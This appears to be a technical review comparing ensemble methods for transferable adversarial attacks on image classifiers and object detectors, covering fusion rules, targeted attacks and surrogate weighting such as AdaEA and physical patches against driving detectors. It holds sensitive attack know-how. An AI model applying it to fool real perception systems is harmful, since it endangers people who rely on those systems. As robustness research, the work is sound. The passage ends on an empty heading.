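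One possible reason is that *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* kept only pictures that all its networks classified correctly, while Zhang and colleagues describe no such filter. Pictures that the victim already misclassifies would raise all three success rates and shrink the gaps between them, so they cannot explain logit fusion's lead.

The 2024 pseudocode also omits the L1 normalisation used in the 2017 experiment, so the fusion rule affects which steps count most in the momentum. This could widen or narrow the gaps, and the more varied networks may therefore not be the only reason for the wider gap in 2024.

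The published averages do not separate the transformers from the convolutional victims. Logit fusion could therefore owe most of its lead to either group.

### Does saturation explain the ranking?

If logit fusion transfers better because it prevents saturated surrogates from losing their influence, several patterns should appear in the 2017 results.

FGSM is the cleanest test because it uses a single gradient, computed at the original image, where all the surrogates are still correct. If they are also confident, loss and probability fusion should give almost the same step, and logit fusion a different one. The averages fit this prediction, with loss and probability fusion 0.5 points apart and logit fusion 2.7 points above the better of the two.

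An iterative attack fools some surrogates before others. Probability fusion, unlike loss fusion, then shifts weight to the surrogates that still classify correctly, so it should pull ahead of loss fusion as the attack proceeds. This prediction also holds, as probability fusion leads by an average of 0.9 points with I-FGSM and 2.8 with MI-FGSM.

The success rates on the surrogates themselves are consistent with this. With I-FGSM, they average 95.5% under loss fusion, 96.9% under probability fusion and 99.7% under logit fusion. An attack that neglects confident surrogates would probably fail to fool some of them within ten steps.

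The similarity of the surrogates also seems to matter. When ResNet v2-152 was the victim, all three surrogates were Inception-type networks, and logit fusion beat loss fusion by only 3.4 points with I-FGSM. When ResNet v2-152 was one of the surrogates, the lead was between 8.5 and 10.8 points. The three rules are identical when surrogates give identical probabilities, so closer agreement among the Inception networks could explain the small lead. The victim changes along with the surrogates, which weakens this inference. But a difficult victim is not enough to explain the small lead. Loss fusion fooled Inception-ResNet v2 almost as rarely as ResNet v2-152 (45.9% and 40.1% of the time, respectively), yet logit fusion's lead on Inception-ResNet v2 was 8.5 points.

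The only cells in which logit fusion lost came from that same set of Inception surrogates. Probability fusion fooled the surrogates 99.9% of the time with I-FGSM and 99.8% with MI-FGSM, against 99.6% for logit fusion with both. These two results contradict Dong and colleagues' statement that logit fusion was consistently better on the attacked networks as well. The margins are tiny, but logit fusion still transferred better to the victim by 2.5 and 2.6 points, so its advantage must involve more than success on the surrogates.

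Saturation fits the pattern well, but the evidence is indirect because neither experiment reports how much each surrogate influenced each step. Pictures made with logit fusion might instead transfer better because it pushes all the surrogates towards the same wrong labels and penalises disagreement between them. This effect would also shrink when the surrogates are alike, so the Inception result is consistent with both explanations.

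An experiment could test whether saturation or shared wrong labels better explains the ranking by keeping a separate loss for each surrogate but removing the saturation. For instance, the attacker could average the surrogates' margins (the correct logit minus the highest wrong one) instead of their cross-entropy losses. If this transferred as well as logit fusion, saturation would be enough to explain the ranking. If it transferred less well, the shared wrong labels would become the more likely cause.

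The equation that *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* gives for logit fusion describes a similar control. It divides each surrogate's logits by the number of surrogates, computes a separate loss for each surrogate and adds the losses. This is a form of loss fusion with much less saturation. With four surrogates, logits of (6, 0) become (1.5, 0), and $1-p_y$ rises from 0.0025 to 0.18 (derived here). However, the paper's algorithm averages the logits before computing a loss, so the paper's results are for ordinary logit fusion.

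Loss fusion performs poorly even though it maximises the average loss over the surrogates, the quantity on which Yao and colleagues base their analysis. A high average loss need not mean a high transfer success rate, because the success rate counts how many pictures fool the victim, regardless of the size of the loss on each one. Yao and colleagues' bound still holds for average loss, but it gives no reason to prefer loss fusion when the aim is a high success rate.

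### What recent attacks use

Many papers take their fusion rule from Dong and colleagues (2017) without testing it again. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020) fused logits because the 2017 results favoured them. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) averaged logits in a hold-one-out test on five convolutional networks. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* also bases its choice of logit fusion on the 2017 paper. Its ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, vary which surrogates the attacker uses and how many are available.

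Logit fusion is a common default, but the scaling study by Liu and colleagues is an exception. Another is *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes its plain baseline as an average of predictions. *BlackboxBench* (2023) avoids the ambiguity by listing logit and loss fusion as separate methods.

The ambiguity can distort comparisons between papers. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* averages logits in its plain ensemble baseline, which it calls "Ens". Zou and colleagues use the same name for a baseline that they describe as averaging predictions. The two papers also disagree about the original 2016 attack. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* says it averages losses, but the attack's published formula averages probabilities.

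A new method's reported gain depends on the baseline. AdaEA, an attack that adjusts the ensemble weights as it runs, beat Zou and colleagues' baseline by an average of 5.0 points against nine transformers, with MI-FGSM as the base attack. It beat the logit-fusion baseline in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* by an average of 1.2 points over eight victims. The surrogates and victims also differed, so the fusion rule is only one possible cause of the smaller lead. Still, a 5-point lead is no larger than the differences between fusion rules in the two direct comparisons, so readers can't interpret such a gain if the paper doesn't specify its baseline's rule.

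The choice of surrogates can matter more than the fusion rule. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* tested several sets of four convolutional surrogates, all with MI-FGSM and logit fusion. Attacks using four VGG networks had a success rate of 45.4% against ViT-B and 43.8% against Swin-B. Using one network from each of four families raised these rates to 59.2% and 60.4%. These gains of about 14 and 17 points exceed the largest average gap between fusion rules in either direct comparison.

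The largest gap in the evidence is that no published experiment seems to vary only the fusion rule on a surrogate set that mixes convolutional networks and transformers. Zou and colleagues used two small transformers and two convolutional networks, but their paper is about a new way of merging gradients. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) used four transformer-based surrogates, and its ablations cover the method's components, settings and computing cost. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* reports that mixing the two kinds of network did no harm under logit fusion, but this leaves probability and loss fusion untested.

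Logit fusion might not transfer best when the surrogates include both convolutional networks and transformers. Even if all the logits are weighted equally, one kind of network could largely determine the sign of the step if its logits are much more sensitive to pixel changes. Loss fusion could increase or partly offset that imbalance, depending on which networks are more confident. Results on convolutional victims are also a poor guide here because Wang and colleagues found that the success of ensemble attacks varies more on transformers than on convolutional networks.

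## Does the ranking change when the attacker wants a particular wrong label?

The ranking probably does change when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Based on the algebra, probability fusion should do worst in targeted attacks, and most of the disadvantage that loss fusion has in untargeted attacks should disappear. There is little experimental evidence. One 2022 study compared all three rules and found that loss fusion did as well as the others or somewhat better, but the test was small and used a different loss from the earlier comparisons.

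### Where each rule concentrates the attack

The gradient formulas keep their form when the wanted label $y^*$ replaces the correct label $y$. If we measure the pull on surrogate $k$ at the wanted label's logit, it is

$$\text{loss: } w_k(1-p_{k,y^*}) \qquad \text{probability: } \frac{w_k\,p_{k,y^*}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_{j,y^*}}\,(1-p_{k,y^*}) \qquad \text{logit: } w_k(1-q_{y^*})$$

An untargeted attack usually begins with loss fusion already saturated, while a targeted attack begins far from its goal. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports that DenseNet-121 gave the target labels supplied with a standard test set an average probability of about 0.000009 on the unaltered pictures. With values that small, $1-p_{k,y^*}$ is practically 1 for every surrogate, and loss fusion gives each one a pull of $w_k$, just as logit fusion does. If the surrogates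 are also confident of the correct label, the two rules take almost the same first step (derived here). In an untargeted attack, loss fusion instead starts out like probability fusion.

The table shows two equally weighted surrogates at three stages of an attack (derived here). The logit column assumes only two labels, but the other pulls don't depend on the number of labels.

| Wanted-label probability: A, B | Loss fusion: A, B | Probability fusion: A, B | Logit fusion: each |
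|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001, 0.001 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.001, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.002, 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.001, 0.9999 | 0.50, 0.00005 | 0.001, 0.0001 | 0.12 |

Probability fusion gives little weight to the resistant surrogate, A. In the first row, neither surrogate is close to predicting the wanted label, but B gets about 100 times A's weight because its probability for that label is 100 times larger. Each step then raises B's probability, which increases its share of the weight. A gets more weight than B only once $1-p_{B,y^*}$ falls below A's probability for the wanted label. In an untargeted attack, this weighting by probability was an advantage.

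Loss fusion does the opposite. It gives A and B equal influence at first, then reduces B's influence as B gets closer to predicting the wanted label. By the third row, A has about 10,000 times as much influence as B. An attacker who wants every surrogate to output the wanted label would choose a weighting like this.

Logit fusion keeps the pulls equal throughout, but its objective can look good while one surrogate still gives the wanted label a low probability. In the third row, the fused probability of the wanted label is already 0.76, although A's is 0.001. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* gives a more extreme example with five two-label surrogates. Their logits for the wanted label are 20, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and each has a logit of 3 for the correct label. The averages are 5 and 3, so the fused probability of the wanted label is 0.88, but four of the five surrogates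 still give the correct answer. This happens because logit fusion averages before applying the softmax, although the paper attributes it to the softmax itself. Averaging the probabilities instead gives the wanted label only 0.33 (derived here).

The paper's remedy divides the averaged logits by a temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 10 lowers the fused probability to 0.55 and so increases the loss. In the five-surrogate example, this can't shift the attack toward the four surrogates that resist it, because all five still receive equal pulls (derived here). In practice, though, a temperature of 1.5 with five surrogates reduced the total loss on the held-out Inception v3 from 4,355 to 3,872. This is probably because ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and a higher temperature spreads the downward push over more of the wanted label's rivals.

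There is also a general argument for loss fusion in targeted attacks. Since no surrogate's loss is negative, $J_k \le J_{\text{loss}}/w_k$, so every surrogate outputs the wanted label when $J_{\text{loss}}$ is near zero. The same is true when $J_{\text{prob}}$ is near zero, but the two rules follow different optimization paths, which matters because the attacker has a limited number of steps and a limited change per pixel. A low $J_{\text{logit}}$ does not guarantee that any particular surrogate outputs the wanted label (derived here).

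The first ensemble attack, from 2016, achieved targeted transfer even though it averaged probabilities. However, it used separate Adam updates for each surrogate, which would have cancelled much of the imbalance that probability fusion creates, so its success is only weak evidence against this analysis.

### The vanishing gradient and the plain logit loss

In a targeted attack, the cross-entropy gradient vanishes near success, as $p_{y^*}$ approaches 1. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that this stops targeted attacks from improving after the first few steps. They proposed dropping the softmax and using the wanted label's logit alone:

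$$L = -z_{y^*}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}} = -1$$

With this plain logit loss, averaging logits and averaging losses are the same operation, because the loss is linear in the logits:

$$\sum_k w_k\,(-z_{k,y^*}) \;=\; -\Big(\sum_k w_k z_k\Big)_{y^*}$$

The left side is loss fusion and the right side is logit fusion. Probability fusion has no counterpart, since the loss involves no probabilities. The attacker still has to choose the weights, and surrogates with larger-scale logits still have more influence. The loss also has no lower bound, so the attacker can keep lowering it by raising one surrogate's logit without changing the others (derived here).

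The vanishing gradient can't fully explain why the plain logit loss succeeds. Zhao and colleagues built on MI-FGSM, whose steps with one surrogate don't depend on the gradient's size unless it becomes too small for the computer to represent accurately. The two losses' gradients also differ in direction, because cross-entropy pushes the rival labels down as well as pushing the wanted one up, while the logit loss only pushes the wanted one up.

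One of the paper's experiments suggests that the gradient's direction matters. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) loss is the gap between the highest other logit and the wanted label's logit. Its gradient has constant size at the logits unless the attacker sets a floor. With one surrogate, it still did consistently worse than the plain logit loss, with or without a floor. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing other labels hinders the attack.

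Some of the later evidence does not fit that suggestion. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) attacked equally weighted surrogates of different designs, and cross-entropy with a temperature of 5 beat the plain logit loss. Cross-entropy lowers the other classes' logits at any temperature, so lowering them is not always harmful. How the attack divides the reduction among those classes may matter more.

With several surrogates, the vanishing gradient does affect the step. Under loss fusion this is useful, because surrogates that are already fooled contribute little and the step depends mostly on the resistant ones.

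Zhao and colleagues tested the losses on ensembles with equal weights and the usual limit of 16/255. They added two common aids to MI-FGSM, random image resizing and gradient smoothing. In the easier test they held out each of six networks in turn, three Inception networks and three ResNets, so the surrogates always included networks similar to the victim. The table gives the average targeted success rate in per cent. Po+Trip is an earlier loss designed to make the gradient grow during the attack.

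| Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6 | 87.7 |
| Po+Trip | 56.8 | 84.4 |
| Plain logit | 57.8 | 88.1 |

The plain logit loss leads cross-entropy by 6.2 points after 20 iterations but by only 0.4 after 100. Po+Trip drops from second place to last. A comparison stopped at 20 iterations can therefore measure an attack's speed more than its final transfer, and the same would apply to comparisons of fusion rules.

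In a harder test, the team held out ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3 in turn, none of which are closely related, and ran 300 iterations. The plain logit loss clearly beat cross-entropy and Po+Trip. The team also made 100 images on all four networks and tested them against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial recognition service. The logit loss had a targeted success rate of 18%, compared with 7% for cross-entropy and 8% for Po+Trip. Its untargeted success rate was 51%, the same as cross-entropy's.

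The choice of target label can reverse the ranking of the losses. When the target was the label ranked second for the original picture, cross-entropy succeeded 89.9% of the time and the plain logit loss 83.8%. When the target was the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 labels, cross-entropy succeeded 25.1% of the time and the plain logit loss 52.8%.

None of these experiments compares fusion rules. The paper gives the surrogates' weights but does not specify whether its cross-entropy attack averages logits, probabilities or losses. For the plain logit loss, averaging logits would give the same results as averaging losses anyway.

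### Experiments that use only one rule

Dong and colleagues compared the three rules only on untargeted attacks, though they write that their findings hold across attack settings. The targeted experiments in their supplement follow the set-up of their logit-fusion tests. The team held out each of seven networks in turn, attacked the other six for 20 iterations and raised the perturbation limit to 48/255, three times the usual value. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent.

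| Held-out victim | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| Inception v4 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 16.1 |
| ResNet v2-152 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 11.4 |
| Three adversarially trained models | 0.1 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.2–0.9 |

Both iterative attacks succeeded on the surrogate ensemble at least 99.5% of the time, so almost all the failures occurred in transfer. If that rate is based on the fused prediction, some individual surrogates may still resist the attack. *Patch-wise++* therefore also averages the success rate over the individual surrogates, which would be worth reporting in any test of fusion rules.

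The FGSM column shows that almost no single-step image succeeds, so the single-step test that worked well for untargeted attacks can't be used to compare the fusion methods on targeted ones.

In targeted attacks, the choice of base attack would matter far more than a fusion rule that gained a few points. In the hold-one-out test in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup*, every attack averaged logits, but average targeted success ranged from 5.5% for MI-FGSM to 56.8% for the paper's own method, which mixes regions of randomly transformed copies of the image and adapts the step size.

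### The one comparison of all three rules

Cai and colleagues compared the rules while designing an attack that also queries the victim. The attack first crafts an image by weighting the surrogates equally and tries it on the victim, and only this first query measures pure transfer. If the image fails, the attack raises or lowers one surrogate's weight at a time, crafts new images and keeps the weights that bring the victim closer to the wanted label.

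The comparison used 20 surrogates, VGG-19 as the victim and 100 images. According to the appendix, averaging losses gave a "similar or even higher fooling rate" than averaging probabilities or logits. The main text goes further and calls loss fusion's performance superior. The paper notes that this disagrees with the earlier claims for logit fusion, though those claims rested on untargeted attacks.

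The result is weak evidence for a ranking. In a related experiment with loss fusion, the attack succeeded 54% of the time on the first query and 96% by the fiftieth. At a 54% success rate, a test on 100 pictures has a standard error of about 5 points, so a modest difference between rules could be due to chance. Later queries adjust the weights, which may make up for a poor rule. The surrogates also included VGG-13 and VGG-16, which are closely related to the victim model.

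The comparison also depends on the loss function. For logit and loss fusion, Cai and colleagues mainly used the C&W loss, which is the strongest rival's logit minus the wanted label's logit, with a floor of $-\kappa$. If every surrogate has the same strongest rival, averaging the logits or the losses gives the same result until the floor takes effect. Under loss fusion, each surrogate then drops out when its own gap reaches the floor. Under logit fusion, only the average gap counts, so one easily fooled surrogate can lower it enough that all of them drop out (derived here). A near tie with a slight advantage for loss fusion is therefore expected with this loss. The difference could be larger with cross-entropy.

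No published experiment seems to vary only the fusion rule in a targeted cross-entropy attack without queries. The derivation predicts that probability fusion would come last in such an experiment, especially with dissimilar surrogates and few iterations. Loss fusion should perform much closer to logit fusion than it does in untargeted attacks, and may outperform it.

Whether the ranking changes depends on why some surrogates resist the attack. Loss fusion puts extra effort into a resistant surrogate, which should help if that surrogate resembles the victim. But if the surrogate is an adversarially trained model, which targeted attacks rarely fool, and the victim is an ordinary network, loss fusion would use much of the permitted change on the surrogate that matters least. Logit fusion would then be safer because it weights the surrogates equally.

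## Should every surrogate count equally?

Equal weights work badly when the surrogates' losses differ greatly in scale. In one attack on object detectors, correcting for scale alone nearly tripled the transfer success rate. Weights that keep adapting during the attack usually beat equal weights, but no published study seems to show that they also beat the simpler method of scaling every surrogate's gradient to the same size before adding them.

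### Weights chosen by hand

Dong and colleagues weighted all surrogates equally in their experiments, but not in their winning entries to the NIPS 2017 contest. Their untargeted entry averaged the logits of eight networks. Seven had a weight of 1/7.25 each (about 14%), and the eighth, an adversarially trained Inception v3, had a weight of 0.25/7.25 (about 3%).

The targeted entry gave most of the weight to adversarially trained models. The organisers varied the perturbation limit between 4 and 16. For limits below 8, the entry gave one third of the weight to an ordinary Inception v3 and two thirds to an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. For larger limits, it used five networks, two with a weight of 4/11 each and three with 1/11 each. Only one of the five was an ordinary network, so the adversarially trained ones had at least 7/11 of the weight.

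The victims in the contest were other teams' defences, so this was a sensible guess about what they would resemble. The paper does not compare the chosen weights with equal ones, so it gives no evidence on whether the chosen weights improved the attack.

Equal weights are also a guess, because an attacker who weights every network equally still favours whichever design appears most often in the collection. Adding an exact copy of a surrogate has the same effect as doubling its weight relative to the others (derived here). In the untargeted entry, four of the eight networks were versions of Inception v3, and together they held 45% of the weight.

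### Favouring the surrogate that is hardest to fool

If the aim is to fool every surrogate, the attacker can keep shifting weight to the one that resists most. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, did this by treating the attack as a contest between the perturbation and the weights. (They are not the team behind the 2026 benchmark. Their paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 as *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*.) Let $F_k(\delta)$ be an attack loss that is low when the perturbation $\delta$ fools surrogate $k$. The attack solves

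$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k F_k(\delta)\;-\;\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(w_k-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

Without the second term, the regulariser, the best $w$ puts all the weight on the surrogate with the highest loss. The attack would then target one surrogate at a time, and the weights would change abruptly. The regulariser penalises moving away from equal weights, so a very large $\gamma$ restores equal weighting. Abrupt changes are still possible when $\gamma$ is near zero.

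The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that lowers the weighted loss and a step on the weights:

$$w \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\Big(w+\beta\big[F-\gamma\,(w-\tfrac{1}{K})\big]\Big)$$

The projection shifts all the weights by the same amount and sets any negative ones to zero, so that they sum to one. If the losses stopped changing and no weight hit zero, each weight would converge to $w_k = 1/K + (F_k-\bar F)/\gamma$, where $\bar F$ is the average loss (derived here). The regulariser sets how much extra weight a surrogate gets for each unit of loss above the average. Replacing the squared distance with a KL penalty of strength one and setting $F_k=\log p_{k,y}$ turns the same problem into untargeted probability fusion (derived here).

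Wang and colleagues tested the method on four small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the usual limit. With equal weights, 48.2% of the pictures fooled all four networks at once, compared with 90.2% with min-max weights. Under equal weights, two of the networks still classified 41.1% and 35.0% of the altered pictures correctly. Min-max weights cut those figures to 7.4% and 5.8%. Accuracy on the other two networks, which were easier to fool, rose only from 1.1% to 2.5% and from 0.1% to 0.4%.

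The gains were 8, 20 and 26 points under three other ways of limiting the perturbation. The paper's headline figures for ensembles are relative increases, not percentage points. They are 40.79% on MNIST and 17.48% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The advantage was largest at moderate perturbation limits.

All of these results measure success on the surrogates, with no separate victim, so they show that min-max weighting solves the optimisation problem well but don't test its effect on transfer. Success on the surrogates may not carry over to a victim, for two reasons. The attack loss is a gap between logits, so a surrogate with large logits starts with a high loss and gets more weight even if a small change to the picture would fool it (derived here). Also, as with loss fusion in targeted attacks, the extra effort spent on the most resistant surrogate is wasted if that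 surrogate is unlike the victim.

### Favouring the surrogate with the smaller loss

A patch attack from April 2026 moves the weights the other way. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a printable patch that makes detectors miss objects. The attack minimises $\sum_k w_k L_k$, where $L_k$ rises with detector $k$'s confidence that objects are present. After each step it updates the weights by

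$$w_k \leftarrow w_k-\eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial w_k}$$

and then normalises them. Since the total is a weighted sum, the derivative with respect to $w_k$ is just $L_k$. The update therefore subtracts $\eta L_k$ from each weight, and the detector with the larger loss loses more (derived here).

Zhu and colleagues wanted to stop detectors with large losses from dominating the patch. That makes sense if a detector's loss is large only because its designers defined it on a larger scale. But a loss can also be large because the patch is failing against that detector. The formula treats both cases the same way, so in the second case it reduces the weight on the surrogate where weight is most needed.

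Adaptive weighting had a small measured effect. The surrogates were YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and the victim was SSD. The attack was scored by the detectors' mean average precision, a measure of accuracy that is lower when the attack is stronger. Removing the adaptive weights raised it from 32.08 to 32.18 on SSD, from 23.61 to 23.90 on YOLOv5 and from 29.27 to 29.66 on Faster R-CNN. Removing a term that keeps the patch smooth raised it by 8.5 points on Faster R-CNN. The paper calls adaptive weighting important, but a difference of 0.1 points on SSD, the only detector not used as a surrogate, does not support that.

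### One update under the two rules

Suppose surrogates A and B start with equal weights, and both rules use a step size of 0.05. The attack still fails on A, with a loss of 3, but is close to succeeding on B, with a loss of 1.

Min-max weighting adds 0.05 times each loss to its weight, which gives 0.65 and 0.55. The projection then subtracts 0.10 from both, leaving 0.55 and 0.45. The patch rule subtracts 0.05 times each loss instead, which gives 0.35 and 0.45, and dividing by their sum gives 0.44 and 0.56. The example also includes a pixel where the gradient is +1 for A's loss and −1 for B's (derived here).

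| Weighting | Weight of A | Weight of B | Combined gradient | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | unchanged |
| Min-max | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.10 | falls, which helps against A |
| Patch rule | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.13 | rises, which helps against B |

The two rules move this pixel in opposite directions. They would move most pixels in the same direction, because the sign step uses only the sign of the combined gradient. After this one update, their results differ only at pixels where the surrogates' gradients have opposite signs and A's is between 0.82 and 1.29 times the size of B's. Modest changes in weight therefore tend to have modest effects, as in the patch experiment.

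Repeated updates can make a larger difference. If the losses stayed at 3 and 1, min-max weighting with $\gamma=3$ would settle at weights of 0.83 for A and 0.17 for B. The patch rule has no such equilibrium. A's weight would fall faster with each update and drop below zero at the fifth, so A would eventually have no influence on the attack (derived here). In a real attack the losses change and the step size may be much smaller, but nothing in the formula moves the weights back towards equality.

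### Putting the losses on one scale

Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, dealt with scale directly. Classifiers nearly all use cross-entropy, but object detectors come with very different loss functions. In their targeted attack, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times Faster R-CNN's. They set each weight to

$$w_k=\frac{\sum_{j} L_j}{K\,L_k}$$

so that $w_kL_k$ equals the average loss for every surrogate. These weights do not sum to one, but a sign step ignores the common factor.

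The attack was meant to make detectors report a chosen wrong object in 500 photographs. The table gives its success rates, in per cent, on the two surrogates and averaged over five victims.

| Limit (of 255) | Weights | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | Five victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Equal | 27.9 | 91.5 | 9.8 |
| 10 | Balanced | 71.1 | 85.7 | 27.9 |
| 20 | Equal | 40.1 | 92.2 | 17.1 |
| 20 | Balanced | 82.7 | 89.8 | 43.0 |
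| 30 | Equal | 43.4 | 91.1 | 19.1 |
| 30 | Balanced | 85.3 | 90.2 | 48.0 |

With equal weights, the attack effectively targeted only YOLOv3. Balancing the weights lowered success on YOLOv3 by a few points, but raised it by more than 40 on Faster R-CNN and also increased it against every victim. This is the clearest evidence that weights affect transfer as well as success on the surrogates, though it comes from an extreme case. The same paper also attacked segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, and found that balancing mattered less because they all used cross-entropy and had losses of similar size.

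Image classifiers also share the cross-entropy loss, but in an untargeted attack their losses can start far apart because some are more confident than others. With two labels, logits of (6, 0) give a loss of 0.0025 and logits of (2, 0) a loss of 0.127. Balancing the losses would weight the confident surrogate 51 times as heavily, which almost exactly offsets its smaller, saturated gradient at the first step. If the attacker kept those weights fixed, the confident surrogate would dominate the combined gradient by about 51 to 1 once the attack had fooled both and neither gradient was saturated.

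Recomputing the weights at every step would avoid this. Each surrogate's influence would be proportional to $(1-p_{k,y})/(-\log p_{k,y})$, which is close to 1 for a confident surrogate and declines slowly as the attack fools it. For logits of (6, 0) and (0, 1), the influences would be 1.00 and 0.56. Under loss fusion, the second surrogate has about 300 times the influence of the first (derived here).

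In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the loss to fall, so the recomputed weights would favour surrogates that are already nearly fooled. A surrogate that gave the target label a probability of 0.00001 would have a pull of only 0.09 (derived here). Dividing by the loss is therefore safe for correcting fixed differences in scale, but when the weights are recomputed, its effect depends on whether the attack is targeted.

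### AdaEA: favouring gradients that work on other surrogates

A surrogate's loss does not show whether its gradient is useful against other networks, so some attacks set the weights in other ways. SMER learns them, and AdaEA sets them by testing each surrogate's gradient on the other surrogates. Chen, Yin and colleagues designed AdaEA for collections that mix convolutional networks and transformers (*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, 2023).

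At each step the attack computes a separate gradient for every surrogate and takes a trial sign step along each one. Let $s_{k,i}$ be the cross-entropy loss of surrogate $k$ on the trial picture made with surrogate $i$'s gradient. The score and weight of surrogate $i$ are

$$\rho_i=\frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j}}$$

Each ratio compares the damage that $i$'s gradient does to surrogate $k$ with the damage that $k$'s own gradient does. With the default $\beta=10$, small differences in these ratios produce large differences in weight. If one surrogate's ratios average 0.8 and another's average 0.6, the first receives $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of the second.

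Using ratios removes differences in loss scale between surrogates. A surrogate that the attack has already thoroughly fooled has a similarly high loss on every trial picture, so its ratios all approach one and it stops influencing the ranking. The scoring takes $K^2$ extra evaluations per step, or 16 with four surrogates (derived here). The formula then weights the surrogates' outputs, but it doesn't show whether these are logits or probabilities.

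The second part of AdaEA is a disparity-reduced filter, which acts on individual pixels. Each surrogate's gradient at a pixel is a vector of three numbers, one per colour. The filter averages the cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of surrogates to get $d$. The similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If $d$ is at or below a threshold of −0.3, the filter sets the combined gradient at that pixel to zero. With I-FGSM, the pixel then does not change in that step.

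The strictness of this threshold depends on the number of surrogates. If $u_k$ is surrogate $k$'s gradient at a pixel, scaled to length one, then

$$\Big\lVert\sum_k u_k\Big\rVert^2=K+K(K-1)\,d\;\ge\;0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\;\ge\;-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With four surrogates, $d$ cannot fall below −0.33, so the filter acts only where the four directions almost cancel. It acts on a pixel where two surrogates push one way and two push the opposite way, but not on one where three oppose one, because $d$ is then zero. With five or more surrogates, the filter does nothing because $d$ never reaches −0.3 (derived here), so an attacker with a larger collection would have to raise the threshold for it to have any effect.

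Chen and colleagues' surrogates were ResNet-18, Inception v3 and two small transformers, ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny. They ran 20 steps of I-FGSM with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and averaged the transfer success rate over four convolutional networks and four transformers.

| Dataset | Equal weights | AdaEA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6 | 45.1 | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.8 | 71.1 | 7.3 |
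| ImageNet | 46.4 | 49.4 | 3.0 |

The gain on ImageNet is a sixth of the gain on CIFAR-10, and it comes mostly from the transformer victims, where success rose by an average of 5.0 points, compared with 1.0 on the convolutional victims. Other teams later measured leads of 1.2 and 5.0 points, which are also far below the CIFAR-10 figure. Against three adversarially trained victims, AdaEA's average success stayed below 3% with every base attack it used.

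An ablation tested AdaEA's adaptive weights and its filter separately and together. Attacks with equal weights and no filter succeeded 27.3% of the time. Adaptive weights alone raised this to 39.8%, the filter alone to 42.4%, and both together to 44.8%. (The paper reports the full gain as 22.4 points, but its averages differ by 17.5.) Adaptive weighting adds only 2.4 points once the filter is in place, so these results are weak support for adaptive weighting. The filter was especially useful on transformers, where it raised success from 23.9% to 47.6%.

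Further CIFAR-10 tests varied the mix of surrogates. The table gives average success rates on three convolutional and three transformer victims, first for equal weights and then for AdaEA.

| Surrogates | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 convolutional, 1 transformer | 9.5 / 22.3 | 6.6 / 30.1 |
| 2 convolutional, 2 transformers | 31.6 / 42.9 | 24.4 / 51.0 |
| 3 convolutional, 1 transformer | 57.3 / 63.8 | 22.5 / 30.6 |
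| 1 convolutional, 3 transformers | 43.8 / 49.7 | 54.5 / 72.8 |
| 3 convolutional | 50.9 / 56.8 | 10.8 / 13.6 |
| 3 transformers | 36.7 / 36.5 | 69.8 / 72.7 |

AdaEA helps most when the surrogates are evenly mixed and least when they are all of one kind. The choice of surrogates can matter more than whether AdaEA is used. Attacks using three equally weighted transformers fooled ViT-B 38.8% of the time and DeiT-B 71.6%, while AdaEA with the evenly mixed set of four surrogates fooled them 31.8% and 59.7% of the time.

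Chen and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the threshold in tests with only ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny as surrogates, where average success peaked at $\beta=10$ and a threshold of −0.3. Raising either setting increased success on transformers and reduced it somewhat on convolutional networks. With two surrogates, the cosine can fall to −1, so a threshold of −0.3 removes pixels with fairly mild conflict. But the main experiments used four surrogates, for which −0.3 is close to the most extreme conflict possible.

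### Favouring the surrogate whose score is rising

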